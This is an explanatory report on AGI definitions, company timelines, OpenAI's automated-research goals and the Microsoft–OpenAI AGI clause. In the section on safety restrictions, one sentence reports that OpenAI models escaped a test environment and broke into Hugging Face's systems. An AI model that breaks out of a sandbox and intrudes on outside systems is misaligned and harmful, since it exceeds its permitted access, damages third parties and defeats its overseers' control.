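# Company plans and timelines for artificial general intelligence

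## What companies mean by AGI and which companies plan for it

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive or economically valuable work. The term distinguishes such a system from narrow software, which may excel at playing chess or reading X-rays but can do nothing else. Mark Gubrud, then a graduate student, used it in a 1997 paper that attracted little notice. Shane Legg came up with it independently a few years later while helping to title a book. He later put it on the front page of the first business plan for DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), which he co-founded in 2010. OpenAI, founded in 2015 and now the maker of ChatGPT, took AGI as its mission.

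The term AGI has no agreed definition. In *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’*, Kahn (2026) reports that some computer scientists avoid the term for this reason, while others suspect that companies like it because a vague milestone is easy to announce. A company's date for AGI is therefore only as informative as its definition of the term.

### The definitions

OpenAI defined AGI in its 2018 charter, a statement of its principles, as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Under this definition, a system must work with little supervision and do better than people, not just as well, at most of the work that people get paid for. OpenAI did not explain whether "most" refers to tasks, jobs or wages, how to test whether a system qualifies, or who would decide. It also promised in the charter to stop competing with a safety-minded rival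 that came close to AGI first. As a rough threshold, this would typically apply once the rival had "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years", but OpenAI did not specify who would estimate that chance.

OpenAI has defined AGI more loosely elsewhere. A 2024 copy of its *Our vision for the future of AGI* uses the phrase "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", which omits both autonomy and economic value. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Altman (2026), kept AGI in the mission but did not define it.

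Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected to the charter's approach. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, point out that some abilities we associate with intelligence have no clear price, and that economic value appears only after somebody puts a system to work. Law or custom might keep a machine out of a job it could do perfectly well. They propose to measure ability alone, on non-physical tasks, in levels:

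| Level | Performance on most cognitive tasks |
|---|---|
| Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person, or somewhat better |
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile |
| Exceptional | At least the 99th percentile |
| Superhuman | Better than everyone |

On each task, a system is compared with people who have the relevant skill, so its English prose is compared with that of fluent, literate adults. In September 2023 Morris and colleagues placed ChatGPT and its rivals at Emerging. They thought Competent was probably the best match for many existing definitions of AGI, but they placed OpenAI's charter definition two levels higher, at Exceptional. Two companies could therefore both honestly announce AGI when one system performs like a median professional and the other like one in the top 1 percent. The levels also don't establish which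 systems have reached them, because the researchers offered no benchmark and declined to set the share of tasks a system must pass.

*Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, published by Google DeepMind in March 2026 (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), divides cognition into ten faculties, including memory, reasoning, learning and social cognition. It proposes testing a system on unpublished tasks, giving the same tasks to a representative sample of adults with at least a secondary education, and comparing the results for each faculty. An independent third party would audit the tasks and results. This is the best answer any developer has given to the question of who decides whether a system is AGI, although the paper names no auditor, and Burnell and colleagues found large gaps in the existing tests for learning, attention and social cognition. The protocol compares a system with educated adults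 in general, rather than with skilled practitioners as DeepMind's 2023 levels do. A system could therefore score above the median in all ten faculties and still be worse at accounting than an ordinary accountant.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, mostly avoids the term "AGI". Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, prefers "powerful AI" and dislikes the "sci-fi baggage and hype" around AGI, as quoted in Arena Magazine's *Life, Liberty, and Superintelligence*. Amodei repeated his definition of powerful AI in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026. It describes a model that is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields and can do anything a person can do from a computer, with more skill than the most capable people. The model works alone for days or weeks on a task, and its owner can run millions of copies, each at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed.

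Part of Amodei's definition of "powerful AI" concerns hardware. A brilliant model would not qualify if its developer could run only a thousand copies of it. A system that beats the most capable humans belongs near the top of Google DeepMind's scale, well above the Competent level, although many people treat "powerful AI" as Anthropic's term for AGI. Amodei doesn't say how to test the comparison with Nobel Prize winners or who would do it.

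Meta and Microsoft have preferred the term "superintelligence", which usually means AI far better than the best people in nearly every field. In 2025 Meta gathered its AI researchers into Meta Superintelligence Labs, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised "personal superintelligence" for everyone. Microsoft set up its own superintelligence team the same year under Mustafa Suleyman, who speaks of "humanist superintelligence", meaning very capable AI that stays under human control. Both phrases describe whom the technology should serve, but not how capable it has to be or who would certify it. The Superhuman level for general systems is a firmer threshold, but Lockwood, who keeps public notes on AI, doubts that anyone can assess superintelligence concretely. Lockwood also notes that people sometimes use the word interchangeably with AGI, so a date for superintelligence may turn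 out to be a date for AGI.

Commercial interests have pushed companies to define AGI more than theory has. OpenAI's contract with Microsoft once made commercial rights depend on whether AGI had been achieved. At different times, the contract left that decision to OpenAI's board, a threshold of about $100 billion in profits, and an expert panel. The companies dropped the clause in April 2026. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces these changes.

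### Laboratory, product, economy

Even with an agreed definition, a date can refer to three different events. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a study for the research organisation RAND that language models largely drafted and researchers checked, separate them as follows:

- **Laboratory:** a system with the ability exists for the first time, probably inside the company that built it.
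- **Product:** people use that ability in widely available products or in their ordinary work.
- **Economy:** the effects on productivity, jobs or national security become large enough to measure.

Sarma and colleagues note that a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right, because they are predicting different things.

Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, but that figure describes the product stage and isn't comparable to one from the economy stage. AI could gain users quickly and still raise productivity slowly. However, sufficiently capable AI might help with its own deployment, which electric motors could not do.

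Companies give separate dates for developing an AI system in the laboratory, releasing it as a product, and seeing its use spread through the economy. In August 2026 Altman told TIME magazine, in an interview that Lockwood quotes, that by the end of the year OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI. OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model as a product in September, at a price of $10 per million input tokens (fragments of words) and $50 per million output tokens, according to The Tribune's *Nvidia Chief Jensen Huang declares arrival of AGI*. Amodei has dated the technology's ability and its spread separately, allowing one to five years for it to work its way into white-collar jobs.

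In *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared* (Roytburg, 2026), the economist Basil Halperin says he would look for evidence of the economy stage in inflation-adjusted interest rates, which should rise by roughly one percentage point for every extra point of expected growth. Rates have risen since 2021, but by far less than the boldest growth predictions imply.

### Forecasts, targets and claims

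A forecast is what a speaker expects to happen, a target is what a company commits to trying to achieve, and a claim is what somebody says has already happened. Amodei made a forecast in January 2026 when he wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, or considerably further. Altman's aim of putting "truly general AI" into as many hands as possible is a target with no date. A missed forecast reflects on the speaker's judgement, but a company may miss a target simply because it ran short of money or chips.

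The categories are harder to separate when executives make predictions about their own products. Altman's statement about the end of 2026 is a forecast about work he directs, and he can also decide what to call the result.

Claims should be the easiest of the three to check if the speaker names the system and defines AGI, because the system already exists. In September 2026 OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that an era of AGI was beginning, and left readers to decide whether it came with "this model, the last one, or the next one". His post, reproduced in ASCII.jp's *「AGIは到来した」NVIDIAジェンスン・フアンCEOが断言 一方で異論も* (2026), is part claim and part forecast, and it is hard to think of an observation that would count against it.

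### One claim, two definitions

In March 2026 Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said "I think we've achieved AGI", according to Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Jensen Huang*. The interviewer, Lex Fridman, had defined AGI as an AI system able to do Huang's job, meaning start, grow and run a successful technology company worth more than a billion dollars. Fridman himself called this definition perhaps ridiculous. When he asked whether such a system was five, 10, 15 or 20 years away, Huang replied, "I think it's now."

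Huang then explained that Fridman had said a billion dollars but hadn't said the business had to last. He said it was possible that an AI agent (a system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks) could write a simple app that a few billion people paid 50 cents to use, and that the business might soon fold. He gave no example of this happening. Shortly afterwards, he put the odds of 100,000 such agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

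So the same systems passed and failed within a few minutes. Fridman's definition had two halves, doing Huang's job and building a billion-dollar company, and Huang said yes to the second on a generous reading and no to something very like the first. (Later coverage, including Roytburg's, credits the definition to Huang. It was Fridman's.)

Those agents would not meet the definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter. They are arguably "highly autonomous", at least while building an app. That they "outperform humans" is harder to establish. Huang's own comparison was with the websites of the internet boom, which people built, so a hit app would show agents matching what small human teams had already done. The agents would fall short on "most economically valuable work", because making one lucky app involves only a small part of the work people do for a living.

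Huang's other remarks in the interview support the same conclusion. He expects Nvidia to employ more software engineers. He also observed that the number of radiologists grew after computers surpassed people at reading scans, because reading scans is a task and the job is to diagnose disease and help patients. His remarks imply that the agents of March 2026 did not meet the charter's definition if "work" means whole jobs, though how close they came is debatable if it means tasks. OpenAI's GPT-5, a slightly older model, also fell well short of AGI under a different definition. Kahn reports that an independent team led by Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety gave it 57% on a scale that uses a well-educated adult as the standard.

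Huang repeated the claim in September 2026, this time about GPT-6 Astra and without defining AGI. Astra was much stronger than the agents he had discussed in March. It scored 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of learning in unfamiliar environments that its makers had launched only that March to expose what AI agents lacked. It also completed 72.6% of tasks on OSWorld 2.0, which tests the use of ordinary computer software. Whether Astra meets the charter's definition is a much closer call than it was for the earlier agents, but these scores do not settle it, because none of the tests covers most paid work and a success rate alone does not show how Astra compares with people. Halperin, who holds that we "absolutely have not achieved AGI", ran a small test in which he asked GPT-5.6 to move his playlists between music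 services and had to supervise it for three hours. That counts against high autonomy in GPT-5.6 but is weak evidence about Astra, a newer model.

### Who needs a date, and for what

Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train the most capable models. They need an expected date for AGI because they must order computing capacity long before customers pay for it. Altman concedes that buying huge amounts of capacity "while our revenue is relatively small" looks weird. Developers use the laboratory date to guide research, but the product date has to be early enough for revenue to cover their costs.

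Cloud platforms such as Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave rent out the data centres. They have to judge how much to build and how long demand will last, and some depend heavily on a single developer. CoreWeave's shares rose 15% after the Astra release, a rise that the analyst Gil Luria attributed to the company's exposure to OpenAI. The categories overlap, since Google is both a developer and a cloud platform, and Microsoft increasingly is too.

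Chip suppliers have a less direct stake in AGI. Nvidia, which had $96 billion of revenue in a single quarter of 2026, needs to know how many chips its customers will want and for how many years. It can prosper without AGI as long as those customers keep buying chips to pursue it. Huang's September post announced AGI's arrival and then turned immediately to the next 400,000 processors coming online. The critic Gary Marcus asked whether Huang had a financial incentive to make the announcement, and TechRadar's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang once again declares ‘AGI has arrived’* treats the post as a sales pitch. Such an incentive is a good reason to want an independent test of the claim, though it doesn't make the claim false.

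Adopters, the companies that buy AI for their own work, have the least use for an AI lab's AGI date. A bank or manufacturer planning its hiring, training and software contracts needs to know when a product will do a particular task, at what price and with how much checking. It can't learn this from a general test score. Burnell and colleagues warn that their cognitive tests cannot replace trials on the workflows where a system will be used.

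### Questions to ask of any date

When interpreting a predicted date for AGI, it helps to know which definition the speaker is using, whether the date refers to a laboratory result, a product release or an economic effect, how likely the speaker thinks it is, and who the audience was.

Altman's August 2026 statement about reaching AGI by the end of 2026 refers to a system in the laboratory that he would personally call AGI. He gave no probability, at least in the passage that Lockwood quotes. OpenAI's chief research officer, Mark Chen, estimated that the company was "80% of the way" there, but that describes its progress, not the probability of reaching AGI by December. Altman was speaking to a magazine interviewer, not a securities regulator. An adopter that wrote "AGI, end of 2026" into its plans on this basis would be relying on one executive's label for a system that it might not be able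 to buy.

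## The dates companies have given

Between 2024 and the end of 2026, OpenAI's and Google DeepMind's dates for AGI moved much closer. Anthropic's dates barely moved, and those of Elon Musk, the founder of xAI, stayed about a year away. The speakers were often predicting different things, from superintelligence to office automation. Where a speaker gave a number of years or days, the last column counts from the date of the statement.

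| Company and speaker | Date | Wording | What the speaker dated | Implied year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Sam Altman | Sept 2024 | "a few thousand days", or longer | Superintelligence | 2030 to 2035 |
| OpenAI, Altman | Sept 2025 | "Very surprised" if not by 2030 | Models that do things people cannot | 2030 at the latest |
| OpenAI, Altman | Feb 2026 | Within two years | Superintelligence | 2028 |
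| OpenAI, Altman | Aug 2026 | By the end of the year | An internal system he would call AGI | 2026 |
| OpenAI, Greg Brockman | 3 Sept 2026 | "Welcome to the AGI era" | AGI, with users to judge | 2026 |
| Google DeepMind, Demis Hassabis | Dec 2025 | Five to 10 years | AGI | 2030 to 2035 |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Jan 2026 | 50% chance "within the decade" | AGI with every human cognitive ability | About 2030, or 2036 |
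| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | May 2026 | 2029 or 2030 | AGI | 2029 to 2030 |
| Google DeepMind, Hassabis | Oct 2026 | Two to three years | AGI | 2028 to 2029 |
| Anthropic, Dario Amodei | Oct 2024 | As early as 2026, or much later | Powerful AI | 2026 at the earliest |
| Anthropic (company) | March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Powerful AI | 2026 to 2027 |
| Anthropic, Amodei | Jan 2026 | As little as one to two years, or considerably more | Powerful AI | 2027 to 2028 at the earliest |
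| xAI, Elon Musk | 2024 | "probably next year, within two years" | AI smarter than the smartest human | 2025 to 2026 |
| xAI, Musk | Sept 2025 | By next year | The same | 2026 |
| Meta, Mark Zuckerberg | July 2025 | "Now in sight" | Superintelligence | None |
| Microsoft, Mustafa Suleyman | Feb 2026 | 12 to 18 months | Automation of most white-collar computer tasks | 2027 |
| Microsoft, Satya Nadella | Early 2026 | Not "anywhere close" | AGI | None |
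| Amazon, Andy Jassy | June 2025 | The next few years | A smaller corporate workforce | Late 2020s |
| DeepSeek, Liang Wenfeng | July 2024 | Two, five or 10 years | AGI | 2026 to 2034 |
| Alibaba, Eddie Wu | Sept 2025 | A certainty | AGI | None |
| IBM, Arvind Krishna | Dec 2025 | 0 to 1% chance with today's methods | AGI | None |

### OpenAI

In his September 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age*, Altman wrote that superintelligence was possible in "a few thousand days" but might take longer. That phrase could mean March 2030 (2,000 days), December 2032 (3,000 days) or September 2035 (4,000 days).

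A year later, Altman told the German newspaper Die Welt that he would be very surprised if, by 2030, there were no "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do". Fortune reported in September 2025 that he thought AI would surpass human intelligence by 2030, but his own words were more careful. He was giving 2030 as an outer limit, and his best guess could be years earlier. In the Die Welt interview he also said that in another couple of years, which would be about 2027, it would be very plausible for AI to make scientific discoveries that people could not make on their own. To him, that would start to feel like superintelligence.

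Altman's statements from early 2026 are hard to reconcile. At the India AI Impact Summit in February, he said superintelligence was about two years away, which NDTV reported as a 2028 date for AGI. At around the same time he told Forbes "We basically have built AGI, or very close to it", and later took the remark back as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". The Forbes exchange comes from Aivora AI's *Sam Altman Interview Highlights 2026*, an unsigned digest and a weak source. In the headlines, OpenAI's date moved from 2030 to 2028 to the present within six months, although Altman had been talking about three different things.

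In August, OpenAI's leaders spoke to TIME magazine in a series of interviews for *Inside OpenAI’s Reboot* (Heath, 2026). Altman gave the end of 2026 as his date for an internal AGI, and Mark Chen put progress towards AGI at 80%. Infobae, an Argentine news site that summarised the interviews, points out that nobody has a scale for measuring 80% of AGI. Even with a scale, we would need to know the rate of progress to work out a date, and the last 20% could easily take longer than the first 80%.

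Altman also gave TIME a hint of what he would count. He hoped that Astra, then still unreleased, would be OpenAI's first model to invent new things in a way that mattered, and he regards that ability as especially close to AGI. OpenAI's charter doesn't mention invention, so a system could earn Altman's label by producing new mathematics and still fail the charter's test on, say, bookkeeping. Latent Space's *OpenAI to reach AGI bar by end-2026* (2026) took him to mean that OpenAI would declare AGI achieved internally by December. Having such a system and declaring it are different events, and outsiders can observe only the second. (The newsletter normally avoids AGI dates, which it calls ill defined and unaccountable.)

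OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, less than two weeks after the interviews appeared. At a press briefing, Brockman went further than Altman had. According to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026), Brockman said he personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI, left users to decide whether Astra met the definition, and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era". He was less definite about whether Astra itself marked the arrival of AGI, saying only "I think it might be about this model".

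Brockman had just given an interview that helps explain the looseness. In Stratechery's *An Interview with OpenAI President Greg Brockman About Astra and Alignment*, he praised Alan Turing for refusing to define machine intelligence and instead proposing to test whether a person can tell the machine from a human in conversation. Brockman agreed with the interviewer's suggestion that the meaning of AGI was still unsettled too, but he did not name a test that Astra had passed or could fail.

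By 5 December 2026, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had announced an era and given a personal opinion, and Altman's deadline was 26 days away. Altman came close to declaring AGI in Abu Dhabi in early November. He said AI had mostly been less clever than the smartest scientists at the start of the year and was now mostly cleverer, according to 24 Kanal's *Сем Альтман переконаний, що штучний інтелект перевершив найрозумніших учених світу*. On 1 December, at Amazon Web Services' annual conference, he said OpenAI's next class of models would be the smartest thing humanity knows of in the universe, and that people's expectations of AI would have "totally changed" by the end of 2027. Business Standard's report of the talk contains no announcement of AGI. Neither Altman nor Brockman applied the charter's definition to a named system in any of these statements. The most direct claim that Astra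 is AGI came from Jensen Huang of Nvidia, a supplier.

A formal declaration of AGI might change little by itself. OpenAI noted in *AI progress and recommendations* (2025) that daily life went on much as before when machines passed the popular version of the Turing test, which people had discussed for decades.

### Google DeepMind

Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, shortened his estimate twice in ten months. In December 2025 he told Axios that AGI could be five to ten years away. In May 2026, after Google's developer conference, he said 2029 or 2030. By October his estimate was two to three years, and he told The Wall Street Journal's magazine "I'm updating nearer and nearer", as Tom's Guide reported in *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*. Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, has said only that there is wide agreement on "sooner rather than later".

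The early end of Hassabis's range came forward by about two years, from late 2030 to late 2028, and the late end by about six, from 2035 to 2029. I would have expected the late end to move less than the early end for anyone who thinks AGI still needs scientific breakthroughs, because nobody can schedule a breakthrough and some chance of a long delay should remain.

 A range one year wide leaves almost none. Hassabis may have been giving a central guess with a little padding.

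In January, though, he told the World Economic Forum that current systems were "nowhere near" AGI and that "maybe we need one or two more breakthroughs" (Kahn, 2026, *AI luminaries at Davos clash over how close human-level intelligence really is*). His definition of AGI is among the strictest any developer uses. The system must show all the cognitive abilities people have, including the creativity of the best scientists and artists, so it would have to come up with important conjectures as well as prove them.

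At Davos he also gave a 50% chance of AGI "within the decade", in the same week that he repeated his estimate of five to 10 years. His median forecast, the date by which he thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, falls at the very start of that range if "the decade" ends in 2030, and about five years later, at the end of the range, if he meant the next ten years.

In April he listed the gaps again for the start-up investor Y Combinator: models do not keep learning from experience, they lose track of information over long tasks, and they still make basic reasoning errors. Tom's Guide attributes part of his growing confidence since then to progress in agents. This progress is good evidence of how much a system can do despite those gaps, but weaker evidence that anyone is about to close them, which his own definition requires. Hassabis has also acknowledged that he chose some of his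 urgent language to make governments and economists pay attention.

If Altman announces AGI in December 2026 and Hassabis still expects it in 2028 or 2029, they may agree about what each system can do but define AGI differently. Altman would be applying his own label to a system inside OpenAI, while Hassabis would be waiting for a system without any cognitive weaknesses that people don't share.

### Anthropic

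Dario Amodei's dates have hardly moved. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he wrote that powerful AI could come as early as 2026 but might take much longer. In March 2025, Anthropic more definitely told the White House's science office that it expected such systems in late 2026 or early 2027. In a January 2026 essay, Amodei wrote that powerful AI could be as little as one to two years away, though it might still take much longer. His earliest date therefore slipped by up to a year in the fifteen months between the two essays, while other developers gave earlier dates than before.

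In his written forecasts, Amodei gives the earliest date powerful AI might arrive, but no latest date. News reports tend to leave out his allowance for delay. Fortune summarised his view in September 2025 as AI beating people "in almost everything" by 2027, and NDTV reported much the same in May 2026. A planner who treats 2027 as his expected date is assuming more confidence than he expressed.

Amodei was less guarded at Davos. Kahn reports that he expected AI to replace the work of all software developers within a year, reach Nobel-level research in several fields within two years, and eliminate half of white-collar jobs within five. Those forecasts run to January 2027, January 2028 and January 2031. They are easier to check than a date for powerful AI because people can count, or at least observe, what each one predicts.

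### Other developers and the sceptics

In 2024 Musk defined AGI as AI smarter than the smartest human, and he thought it would probably arrive the next year or within two years. In September 2025 Fortune reported that he expected it by 2026. Musk did not say what the AI had to be smarter at, so it is unclear whether a system that beats every mathematician but cannot run a small office would count.

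In a July 2025 letter on "personal superintelligence", Mark Zuckerberg wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight" and that the rest of the decade would likely decide the path the technology takes. He was not predicting that superintelligence would arrive by 2030. Amazon has a research group named after AGI, but the forecast its chief executive, Andy Jassy, gave employees in June 2025 was about staffing. He expected AI to shrink the corporate workforce over the next few years.

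Microsoft's leaders gave very different impressions in early 2026. Suleyman told the Financial Times in February that AI would fully automate most white-collar tasks done at a computer within 12 to 18 months, or by August 2027 at the latest. Satya Nadella, the chief executive, responded to Altman's claim to "basically have built AGI" by saying he did not think "we are anywhere close", according to Aivora AI. The two positions are compatible if AGI means much more than automating office tasks.

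Chinese developers have given wider ranges or no dates. Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, told the Chinese outlet 36Kr in July 2024 that AGI might take two, five or 10 years and would arrive within our lifetimes. Eddie Wu, chief executive of Alibaba, called AGI a certainty and a stage on the way to superintelligence at the company's cloud conference in September 2025. He gave no year for AGI, but said that by 2032 Alibaba's data centres would use ten times as much energy as in 2022.

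The sceptics mostly dispute the method and so decline to name a year. Arvind Krishna, chief executive of IBM, put the chance that today's known technology leads to AGI at 0 to 1% in a podcast interview in December 2025. His estimate does not rule out AGI arriving soon by some other route. Yann LeCun, who left Meta in November 2025 to found a rival laboratory, made the fullest argument at Davos. He holds that large language models (systems trained mainly to predict text, the basis of ChatGPT and Claude) succeed because "language is easy". He argues that they lack a "world model", an internal picture of how things work that would let them predict the results of their own actions, and that more text will not supply one. As evidence, he cited the lack of domestic robots and of cars that can drive themselves anywhere.

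LeCun's argument counts more against dates for AI that matches people in every respect than against dates based on definitions restricted to work at a computer, such as Amodei's. LeCun also said he could not imagine building agents that cannot foresee consequences. By the autumn of 2026 developers had agents doing hours of research work, so either language models can predict consequences well enough for that or agents need less foresight than he thought.

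### Why companies date the automation of research

Any date for AGI depends on how fast AI research goes, and AI might do some of that research. If agents can write the code for an experiment, run it and interpret the result, a developer reaches its next model sooner, and that model can take over more of the research. OpenAI calls this process recursive self-improvement. The Information describes an automated AI researcher as a holy grail for companies like OpenAI. It gives this as one reason they have worked so hard on coding, since programming skill helps a model run experiments.

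Research is also convenient for setting a milestone. It is narrower than "most economically valuable work", it happens on computers, and the company's own staff do it, so the company can see which tasks they hand over to agents and whether the agents finish them. In *Research acceleration* (September 2026), OpenAI added public-benefit reasons for automating research. Automated research could make advanced AI cheaper and help build defences against dangerous systems, and an automated researcher could work on alignment, the problem of getting AI to do what people intend. OpenAI also wrote that it does not yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely and that rapid self-improvement is not necessarily a goal it should pursue.

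OpenAI gave two dates in an October 2025 livestream. Altman said "we think it is plausible" to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028, as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*. "Plausible" is a weak word for a forecast, but Altman also called the two objectives the core thrust of OpenAI's research programme, which made them targets. By March 2026 OpenAI had made the automated researcher its "North Star", and its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, was describing "a whole research lab in a data center" (Heaven, 2026, *OpenAI is throwing everything into building a fully automated researcher*).

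The second target has since become more modest, though the year is still 2028. In September 2026 OpenAI described the system it hopes to have by March 2028 as one that works "under human supervision". The change may date from June. Tokenfeed's *OpenAI discovers humans are in fact worth keeping around* mocks a post in which Altman and Pachocki replaced full automation with a "tandem" of people and machines. Tokenfeed is a satirical site, so it is a poor source for the details.

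### The research intern

Before the deadline, OpenAI researchers began saying that the first target was within reach. In July Noam Brown, a senior researcher, told The Information that he would choose GPT-5.6 over a human research intern for most tasks. In August Pachocki said that Astra was the intern he had been aiming for. He told TIME that it could take an idea for an experiment, implement it in OpenAI's code, run it and return the results. On 6 September OpenAI announced that it had reached the goal.

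OpenAI defined an intern as a system that can do "well-defined research tasks" under human direction, including tasks that would take a skilled researcher several days. The definition does not specify how often the system must succeed or how much direction it may receive. Fortune (2026) noted that OpenAI had met the goal by its own metrics. The success rates OpenAI has highlighted cover tasks of up to eight hours, and in the six months before the announcement, more than half of the successes on tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. The published figures therefore support the claim that the system can do well-defined tasks under direction, but give little direct support for the claim that it can do tasks lasting days.

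The September figures show that OpenAI's researchers use agents heavily. In mid-August the research organisation ran 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, whereas before June agents had run for less total time than people worked. The number of experiments per active experimenter reached a record in August, though OpenAI's computing capacity had also grown. Attendance fell at the office hours several teams held to help colleagues fix broken experiments, and one team stopped holding them. High-level planning remained a tiny fraction of what the agents produced.

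Safety restrictions can also affect the schedule. In July OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In August it restricted Astra to more secure computers because of its hacking ability, and the computing used for Astra-class training experiments fell a further 59% the following week. OpenAI used about 85% of the freed capacity for work on other models. Such restrictions delay the strongest models, which a 2028 researcher would depend on, even when very few chips are idle.

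### OpenAI's November measurements

In November OpenAI published a second report, also called *Research acceleration*, with longer data series. Agents completed an estimated 46% of two- to four-hour research tasks on their own in October, up from 23% in March. On tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. Task lengths are estimates of how long a person would need.

The averages hide large differences between kinds of work. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 35% at launching them, so they still need a person close by. They succeeded 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that serve models to users. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* gives figures for broader categories between August and October: 69% for communication, 58% for analysis and 43% for building research infrastructure.

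Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the rise may come from changes in which tasks researchers delegate. This could distort the trend in either direction. If researchers learn what agents are good at and send them more of it, the success rate goes up with no change in ability. The rate could also understate the improvement if researchers come to trust agents and send them harder problems. Separating the two effects would require repeating a fixed set of tasks each month. The scoring is also uncertain, because for the September report OpenAI used an AI agent to judge whether tasks had succeeded and left out those whose outcome was unclear.

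Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a more basic objection. A success rate near 50% is a low bar for work that nobody checks, so Naam asks how long a task can be before agents' success rate falls below 80%. At OpenAI, the limit is about 16 minutes, after adjusting for ambiguous or impossible requests. At Google, which has published similar data, it is about nine minutes. Estimates from benchmarks, the standardised tests behind many forecasts, are 33 times as long as the OpenAI figure and 41 times as long as the Google figure. Benchmarks need tasks that a computer can mark right or wrong, while real work involves unclear instructions and unfamiliar code.

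This is a serious problem for anyone who converts benchmark scores directly into a date for automated research. It matters less for whether agents are useful now. If a researcher can check a result in ten minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time on a three-hour task saves a great deal of labour, and researchers can run several at once. OpenAI's researchers evidently find agents useful. Their median daily use reached $2,400 at list prices in October, up from a little over $600 in mid-August, and Emberson reports the growth rate in *Coding-agent use at OpenAI is doubling roughly every month*. In an internal survey, 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with the newest internal model to having a mid-career engineer plus a 2024 model. However, spending measures what goes into research rather than what comes out, and OpenAI's staff don't pay for their use.

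Research ideas still come mainly from people. Researchers who worked on the first stage of training for GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to a human. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some said they developed ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and one said that a main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. Colleagues working on later training and safety monitoring still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some complained that agents lack "research taste", a sense of which experiments are worth running. One had "no confidence" that people would keep their lead in ideas for long.

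### Independent evidence on research ability

OpenAI's figures come from its own staff and its own scoring. On 20 November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published evidence from its tests of public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that the abilities relevant to AI research were improving fast and getting harder to measure. METR has also examined Anthropic from the inside. As Naam recounts, it estimated that Anthropic's internal index of model ability rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, and judged that AI-assisted research probably accounted for most of the acceleration by October 2026. The economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that higher spending and other inputs appear to explain much of the acceleration, and leave open how much came from AI. The cause matters for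 dates because a speed-up from buying more chips lasts only as long as the company can keep buying them.

OpenAI's two remaining dates are also hard to reconcile. Altman expects AGI inside the company by the end of 2026, but the automated researcher is not due until March 2028, 15 months later. AI research is economically valuable work, and OpenAI has trained its models for it more deliberately than for almost any other profession. A system that outperforms people at most paid work could in principle still be unable to do AI research without supervision. It seems more likely that Altman is using a looser standard for AGI than the charter's. The date for the automated researcher gives outsiders more to check than the date for AGI.

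## The Microsoft–OpenAI contract clause on AGI

OpenAI's contract with Microsoft, its largest investor, tied money and rights to the arrival of AGI, so the two companies had to agree on who would decide that it had arrived, and how. Until April 2026, an OpenAI executive's statement that AGI had arrived could therefore have had legal effect, though such statements usually have none.

### Licensing "pre-AGI" technology

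Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019. OpenAI needed money for computing power but did not want to become a product company. According to the announcement that Willison quotes, it planned instead to license "some of our pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner for selling them.

The 36-page contract became public only in 2026, as an exhibit in Elon Musk's court case against Altman. *Microsoft and OpenAI’s definition of AGI was just revealed* (2026) reports that the contract repeats the charter's definition of AGI almost word for word.

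In November 2023 VentureBeat reported that the six directors of OpenAI's non-profit parent would decide when the company had achieved AGI. Microsoft's licences and other commercial terms would not cover any system they judged to be AGI. Three of the six directors (Altman, Brockman and the chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever) also worked for OpenAI.

The clause gave OpenAI a reason to declare AGI early, because it would then keep its most valuable system for itself, while Microsoft benefited from any delay. But OpenAI also needed Microsoft's money to pay for computers, and an early declaration would have antagonised Microsoft. That same month, Altman said he hoped for more funding from Microsoft because there was "a lot of compute to build out between here and AGI".

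Anthony Casey, a law professor at the University of Chicago, told VentureBeat that leaving such a decision to a board was unusual, but that he saw no legal obstacle. He thought the structure could still lead to a "big dispute". When a non-profit owns a business outright, no minority shareholder can object if the mission conflicts with profit, but OpenAI had Microsoft as a minority investor.

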